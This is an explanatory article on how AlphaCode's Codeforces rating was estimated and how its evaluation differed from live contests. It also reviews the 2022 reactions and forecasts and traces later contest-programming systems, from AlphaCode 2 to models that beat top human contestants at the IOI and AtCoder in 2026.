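The team also estimated the Codeforces rating AlphaCode would have earned. They updated the rating after each of the ten contests, in order, and averaged the results of the three runs to get 1238. They had to reconstruct Codeforces' rating method, but their version was off by less than 15 points when they checked it against other contestants' ratings. Una_Shem's post had put the rating at about 1300.

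Codeforces ratings are based on how likely one contestant is to beat another. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, a benchmark that gives language models comparable ratings, find the rating r that matches a rank m in a contest with n human participants by solving

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r-r_i)/400}}$$

Here r_i is the rating of participant i, and each term is the chance that this participant beats someone rated r. The sum is the number of participants expected to finish ahead of that person. Raising r lowers every term, so only one rating fits a given rank. By their account, Codeforces then moves a contestant's rating halfway towards the rating that fits the latest result.

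The latest contest has about half the weight in the final rating. AlphaCode did best in its last contest, 1623, so the order of the contests probably raised its estimated rating.

Ten contests is also a small sample for a system that solves so few problems in each. Most of the models that Quan and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 rating points between contests, because solving one more problem changed the rating a lot. If AlphaCode varied as much, even a simple average of ten contests would have a standard error of roughly 95 to 160 points.

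The choice of contests and the order of submissions can also affect a model's rating. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on contests from 2025. Submitting all the wrong programs before the correct one, instead of after it, changed a model's rating for a single contest by up to 394 points. One model's rating also differed by 1,122 points between two of Codeforces' difficulty divisions. DeepMind had less room to choose favourable settings because it used every large contest in the period and ordered submissions by cluster size. The threshold of 5,000 participants probably excluded contests reserved for people rated 1900 or higher, but AlphaCode could not have entered those anyway.

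### Who AlphaCode outranked

AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was higher than the ratings of 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months, but its average rank was slightly below the middle. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger contestants compete more often. For example, if 28 of every 100 active users are rated above AlphaCode and enter contests three times as often as the other 72, they make up about 54% of a typical field. That would place AlphaCode close to the average rank that DeepMind found.

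New accounts may also have inflated the 72%. When MikeMirzayanov changed the system in 2020, he explained that Codeforces displays a new account's rating as 0 but uses 1400 in its calculations. The difference disappears over the first six rounds. After one round, a newcomer's displayed rating is typically around 500, which may be far below their real level. If DeepMind used displayed ratings, many newcomers would count as weaker than AlphaCode only because their accounts were new.

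Later figures place AlphaCode closer to the median. In 2024, a Codeforces user called 123gjweq2 calculated a median rating of 1143 among recently active users who had entered at least six contests. By the formula above, someone rated 1238 has a 63% chance of beating a contestant at that median. Quan and colleagues' table of all participants' ratings in November 2024 puts 1238 at about the 61st percentile. The users had changed since 2021, so neither figure replaces the 72%, but both suggest that 1238 is only moderately above the median. Codeforces gives users with that rating the title "Pupil", its second lowest.

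These figures compare AlphaCode with Codeforces competitors, not with the "average programmer" of some 2022 headlines. Codeforces users choose to practise and compete in timed algorithmic contests, and Li and colleagues describe them as a small, selected subset of programmers. Many professional programmers never enter such contests, which do not test most of what they do at work.

AlphaCode's rank in a contest depends on which participants the scoreboard includes. Stronger contestants can enter the easier divisions unofficially, and darkkcyan listed the winners of contest 1623 both with and without these unofficial entrants. If the official scoreboards that DeepMind used left them out, AlphaCode's ranks are somewhat better than they would have been against everyone who took part.

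### Differences from a live contest

The most important departure from contest conditions involved problems that accept several correct answers. The example tests show only one answer, so AlphaCode's filtering would discard a correct program that printed a different one. To avoid this, the team replaced the answers in the example tests with those that most human solutions gave. Those solutions were available only after the contest, so a live entrant could not have done the same. The change affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one run, including those that took more than ten submissions.

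Li and colleagues call this a slight advantage, but they did not measure how AlphaCode would have ranked without it. The advantage could have been larger, because AlphaCode often solved only one or two problems in a contest, and solving one fewer could lower its rank by tens of percentage points.

Submitting after the contest also gave AlphaCode better feedback. A live contestant whose program passes the pretests may find out too late that it fails the full tests. AlphaCode's programs were immediately run on the full tests, including any that contestants had added by hacking, and if one failed, the system could submit the next. The team thought the effect was small, which is plausible for easy problems that AlphaCode solved on the first attempt. Quan and colleagues also submit programs only after contests, because Codeforces' rules now bar people from testing AI systems in live ones.

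The assumed 7,500 chips running for two hours amount to 15,000 chip-hours per contest, far more computing power than a human contestant uses. Li and colleagues report that sampling and training both required hundreds of petaFLOPS-days, where one petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Contest scores don't reflect this computation, although it made possible both the large number of samples and the early submissions that raised AlphaCode's rank.

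## Reactions in 2022, tested against later systems

Readers in 2022 disagreed about AlphaCode's heavy use of computation. Some were astonished that a program could solve such problems at all. Others expected the method to reach its limit soon because it needed a million attempts. Later contest results settle several of these disagreements.

### Praise

DeepMind published two endorsements with its announcement. Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require people to invent an algorithm, which he considered the hardest part. The results exceeded his expectations, and he put AlphaCode at the level of "a promising new competitor". Petr Mitrichev, a world-class contestant who worked at Google, was impressed that AlphaCode could make progress on problems that demand creativity. These are not independent reviews, because DeepMind chose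 what to publish, but Mirzayanov named a specific ability he had expected AI to lack, inventing algorithms.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked through the example problems in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. One of them, about n singers, is a system of linear equations presented as a story. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such a system, takes time proportional to n³, but AlphaCode found a trick that takes time proportional to n. Aaronson listed the obvious objections, including the million samples, the huge training set and the mediocre rank, and set them aside. Compared with the AI of his student days, he wrote, it was as if a dog had begun to hold conversations in English and people were complaining about its grammar.

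J. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the commentary that *Science* published alongside the paper. In passages that the technology site GeekWire quotes, he was most surprised that AlphaCode had no built-in knowledge of how computer code is structured and learned it all from examples. Kevin Ellis of Cornell University was more struck by clustering, a step that DeepMind had designed by hand. He called it the most innovative step, according to Slashdot's *AI Learns To Write Computer Code In 'Stunning' Advance*, which summarises a news story in *Science*.

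### "Monkeys typing Hamlet"

Ernest Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, also called the system astonishing and its programs intricate and clever. However, he saw "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in the method, because the model, though remarkably well trained, still had to generate a large number of candidate programs.

Davis expected the number of samples to grow exponentially with the length of the program. A simple model shows why. Suppose each line has the same chance q of being right, independently of the others. A program of n lines is then correct with probability qⁿ, so the system needs about

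$$\frac{1}{q^{n}}$$

samples to get one correct program. If 20 lines take a million samples, q is about 0.5 and 200 lines take (10⁶)¹⁰ = 10⁶⁰. Davis gave that number as a possibility for a 200-line program, which is about what second-year computing students write for an ordinary assignment, and added that only an experiment could settle it.

The estimate depends heavily on q. With q = 0.9, a 200-line program takes about 1.4 billion samples, and with q = 0.99 it takes seven or eight. A million is also a high starting point, because AlphaCode solved more than half as many problems with a thousand samples as with a million.

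A colleague of Aaronson's made the same point about exponential growth, and Aaronson added it to his post. Aaronson compared AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction, which does something impressive but whose signal shrinks exponentially as the number of instructions grows. The comparison suggests that a system able to find and fix its own mistakes could avoid this loss, because it would not have to get a whole program right on the first try.

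Davis's other main objection was that AlphaCode depended completely on the example tests. He argued that human contestants could usually manage without them, while AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for easy problems. In DeepMind's experiment with the simplified Cherry problem, 17.1% of the samples were correct, so ten unfiltered samples would include a correct one about 85% of the time. The estimate is more realistic for problems where only one sample in many thousands is correct.

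He also noted that people had written the filtering and selection code by hand, with little or no machine learning. He didn't criticize AlphaCode for this, but thought it mattered to anyone who cited the system as proof that machine learning alone was enough.

Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, suggested a different version of the dog analogy in a comment on Aaronson's post. His dog speaks in eloquent paragraphs and makes fewer grammatical mistakes than most people, but is hardly better than an ordinary dog at reasoning over longer periods. On this view, AlphaCode already wrote fluent code but was weak at sustained thought.

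### The "average programmer" headline

Davis quoted a headline that had DeepMind calling its system "as good as an average human programmer", and pointed out that DeepMind had made no such claim. In its announcement, DeepMind compared AlphaCode with the median competitor and described the system as "far from winning competitions".

The headline may have understated AlphaCode's ability on contest problems, because Codeforces contestants are a selected group, but it was far too strong as a statement about programmers' jobs. In *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, the software developer James Shore described the core of programming as working out what people want and expressing it in a way that is easy to change later. He considered algorithms and mathematics a very small part of that work. Hendler (2023), in *Understanding the limits of AI coding*, a reply to the *Science* articles, stressed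 that such systems were far from useful for applications with millions of lines of code. Sam Skjonsberg, an engineer at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told GeekWire that contest scores also leave out whether people can understand the code. Better contest results cannot answer these three objections, because contests do not test the abilities they concern.

### Forecasts

Codeforces users made many predictions in the comments under Una_Shem's post in February 2022. These are individual opinions, and the votes reflect only what some readers of one thread liked.

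One user was amazed by AlphaCode but seriously doubted that any AI would consistently solve much harder problems within about 20 years. That comment had a net score of 273. Another user, whose comment had a net score of zero, asked whether AI would ever beat "tourist", the site's most famous contestant, and answered "at least not in our century". A third predicted that AI would beat tourist in about ten years. A technical argument for slow progress was that DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, but no one knew a good way to produce large amounts of new training data for programming contests.

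A user who had once hoped to become a professional Go player disagreed in a comment with a net score of 148. He recalled that no decent Go player had given DeepMind's AlphaGo any chance before it beat the champion Lee Sedol. He saw no strong barrier to AI learning harder algorithms, although he thought it could not yet invent them.

DeepMind researcher Yujia Li told GeekWire in December 2022 that there was "a massive gap" between AlphaCode, which solved about 30% of problems with ten submissions, and top programmers, who solved more than 90% with one.

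### The need for samples

Google DeepMind released AlphaCode 2, which used models based on Google's Gemini, in December 2023. It still drew up to a million samples per problem, according to the news site The Decoder, and solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests. DeepMind reported 25% for the original system and estimated that AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of entrants on average. It also reported that AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples per problem to match the original's results with a million. In the simple model above, that corresponds to q rising from 0.50 to 0.79 for a 20-line program.

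Chilli, a Codeforces user, identified the accounts that DeepMind had used for AlphaCode 2, reconstructed one run from their submissions and calculated a rating of 1630 over 11 of the contests. That is about 400 points above AlphaCode but well below 1900, the boundary between two Codeforces titles, where DeepMind had placed the system. Speed raised AlphaCode 2's rating, as it had AlphaCode's. In one contest the system performed at a level of 2196, although contestants at levels as low as about 1640 had solved the same problems. Chilli also questioned the choice of contests, which left out some from the same period and included one that the organisers had declared unrated halfway through.

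AlphaCode 2 solved one problem rated 3200 but almost nothing else above 1600. Its program for that problem closely resembled published solutions, which led Chilli and others to worry that the training data had included them. The team replied that it had kept all the test problems, solutions and tutorials out of training, and that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on, far more than in the test contests. That difference is good evidence against a leak of the whole test set, but not against a leak of one problem. Without that problem, the solve rate would still be about 42%, though AlphaCode 2 would have ranked lower in that contest.

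By 2026, a model could often solve a contest problem with one sample. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of Nvidia's Nemotron models on contest problems and tested them on the 12 problems from the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a championship for university teams. With a single sample per problem and no selection, the larger model solved 57.4% of the problems on average and the smaller one 51.0%.

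The smaller model has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion of them for each token, while AlphaCode has 41 billion. Alexander Kruel, another commenter on Aaronson's post, had predicted that larger models would need far fewer samples. This model did need far fewer, but mainly because of better training. Ficek and colleagues produced new training data by having a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million solutions with the reasoning that led to them. Fine-tuning on these raised the smaller model's ICPC solve rate from 16.9% to 47.3%, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that passed all the tests, accounted for the rest of the gain.

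A sample now includes long reasoning before the program. The smaller Nemotron model's answers were up to 255,000 tokens long in training, while AlphaCode's programs had at most 768. Even so, a million maximum-length AlphaCode programs would contain about 3,000 times as many tokens as one such answer. Contest programs are too short to test Davis's 200-line case directly, but these results show that its premise, that a 20-line program takes a million samples, no longer holds.

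### Hand-built selection

AlphaCode 2 still had the weakness Davis had identified. Many of its wrong submissions had passed the example tests, and in every run it failed to solve one problem rated only 1200, despite many attempts. Chilli guessed that the examples for that problem contained too little information for filtering to work.

Ficek and colleagues built on AlphaCode's sampling and clustering but added a way to learn from failed submissions. They tested their method, GenCorrect, on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The IOI divides each problem into subtasks that earn partial credit, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and see their scores.

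GenCorrect works in five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system discards invalid ones and chooses up to ten that differ as much as possible. It does this by repeatedly adding the program farthest from those already in the chosen set C:

$$c_{\text{next}} \in \arg\max_{c \notin C}\ \min_{z \in C}\ \bigl[1 - \text{sim}(c, z)\bigr]$$

Here sim(c, z) measures how similar two programs are. The expression selects the candidate farthest from its nearest neighbour in C. The system groups every program with the chosen one it most resembles and submits the most promising program from each group. In the next round, the model receives the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs, and tries to improve on them. AlphaCode moved on to its next cluster after a failure and never revised a program.

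These are the average scores on the IOI 2025 problems, out of 600. The threshold for a gold medal was 438.3.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per problem | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, first round (10 submissions) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, five rounds (50 submissions) | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| 200 samples, best score on each subtask | 461 | 505 |

The last row counts every sample, as pass@k does, so it gives an upper bound. For the larger model, choosing ten programs out of 200 scored about 160 points below that bound, so selection without feedback was still a serious bottleneck. Four rounds of revision recovered almost all of the difference, but they also required up to 800 more samples, so the gain can't be attributed to feedback alone.

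Revision helped much less on the ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program is correct. It raised the number of problems solved, out of 12, from 9.0 to 9.6 for the larger model and from 8.6 to 9.4 for the smaller one. Davis's point about outside checks therefore still partly applies, although the useful check is now the judge's scores, which human contestants also see, rather than the example tests.

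More samples can partly make up for weak selection. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model of the same size that scored 439.28 points on the IOI 2025 problems within 2,000 generations, just enough for gold, and 507.66 within 5,000.

OpenAI's systems seem to rely less on hand-built components, although the company has disclosed little about them. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, its system solved all 12 problems (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). GPT-5, a general-purpose model, solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access. A model that can run code can write its own tests, so it depends less on the examples in the problem statement.

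### The best human contestants

In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of their larger model, adapted for the competition, on the IOI 2026 problems before they were made public. This ruled out the kind of leak that people had suspected with AlphaCode 2. The model had the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants, and it scored 535.4 points out of 600. The top contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, which Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings.

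An OpenAI system had already beaten an even stronger field in July, at the World Tour Finals of the Japanese contest site AtCoder. In one of the most popular replies to Una_Shem's post, a commenter had asked how AlphaCode would rank in AtCoder's hardest regular contests. The AtCoder finals have an algorithm division, which requires exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) says the 12 human finalists were among the best in the world and that OpenAI's models had not been good enough for this division a year earlier.

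OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved problems C or E. Given the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the runner-up must have solved A, B and D. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the match was public, the problems were new, and AtCoder's judge scored both sides. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model with "a small harness" for using more computation during the contest.

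The match also tested the two abilities that people had found lacking in 2022. Przemysław Dębiak, a champion programmer known as Psyho, said that AtCoder's algorithm problems take a lot of thought and relatively little implementation. Success on them therefore depends on inventing the algorithm, which Mirzayanov had called the hardest part. Barak had expressed doubt about reasoning over longer periods. In the match, the system failed several times on problems D and E in the first two hours, solved D after about three hours and then solved E. Dębiak said that AI was past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was helpless.

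The forecast that AI would go 20 years without consistent success on much harder problems was proved wrong within five, and the former Go player's warning proved right. The predictions about tourist were about one person on Codeforces, so a win on another site does not strictly test them. But an AI system beat a field of the world's best contestants about four and a half years after a commenter said it would not happen this century.
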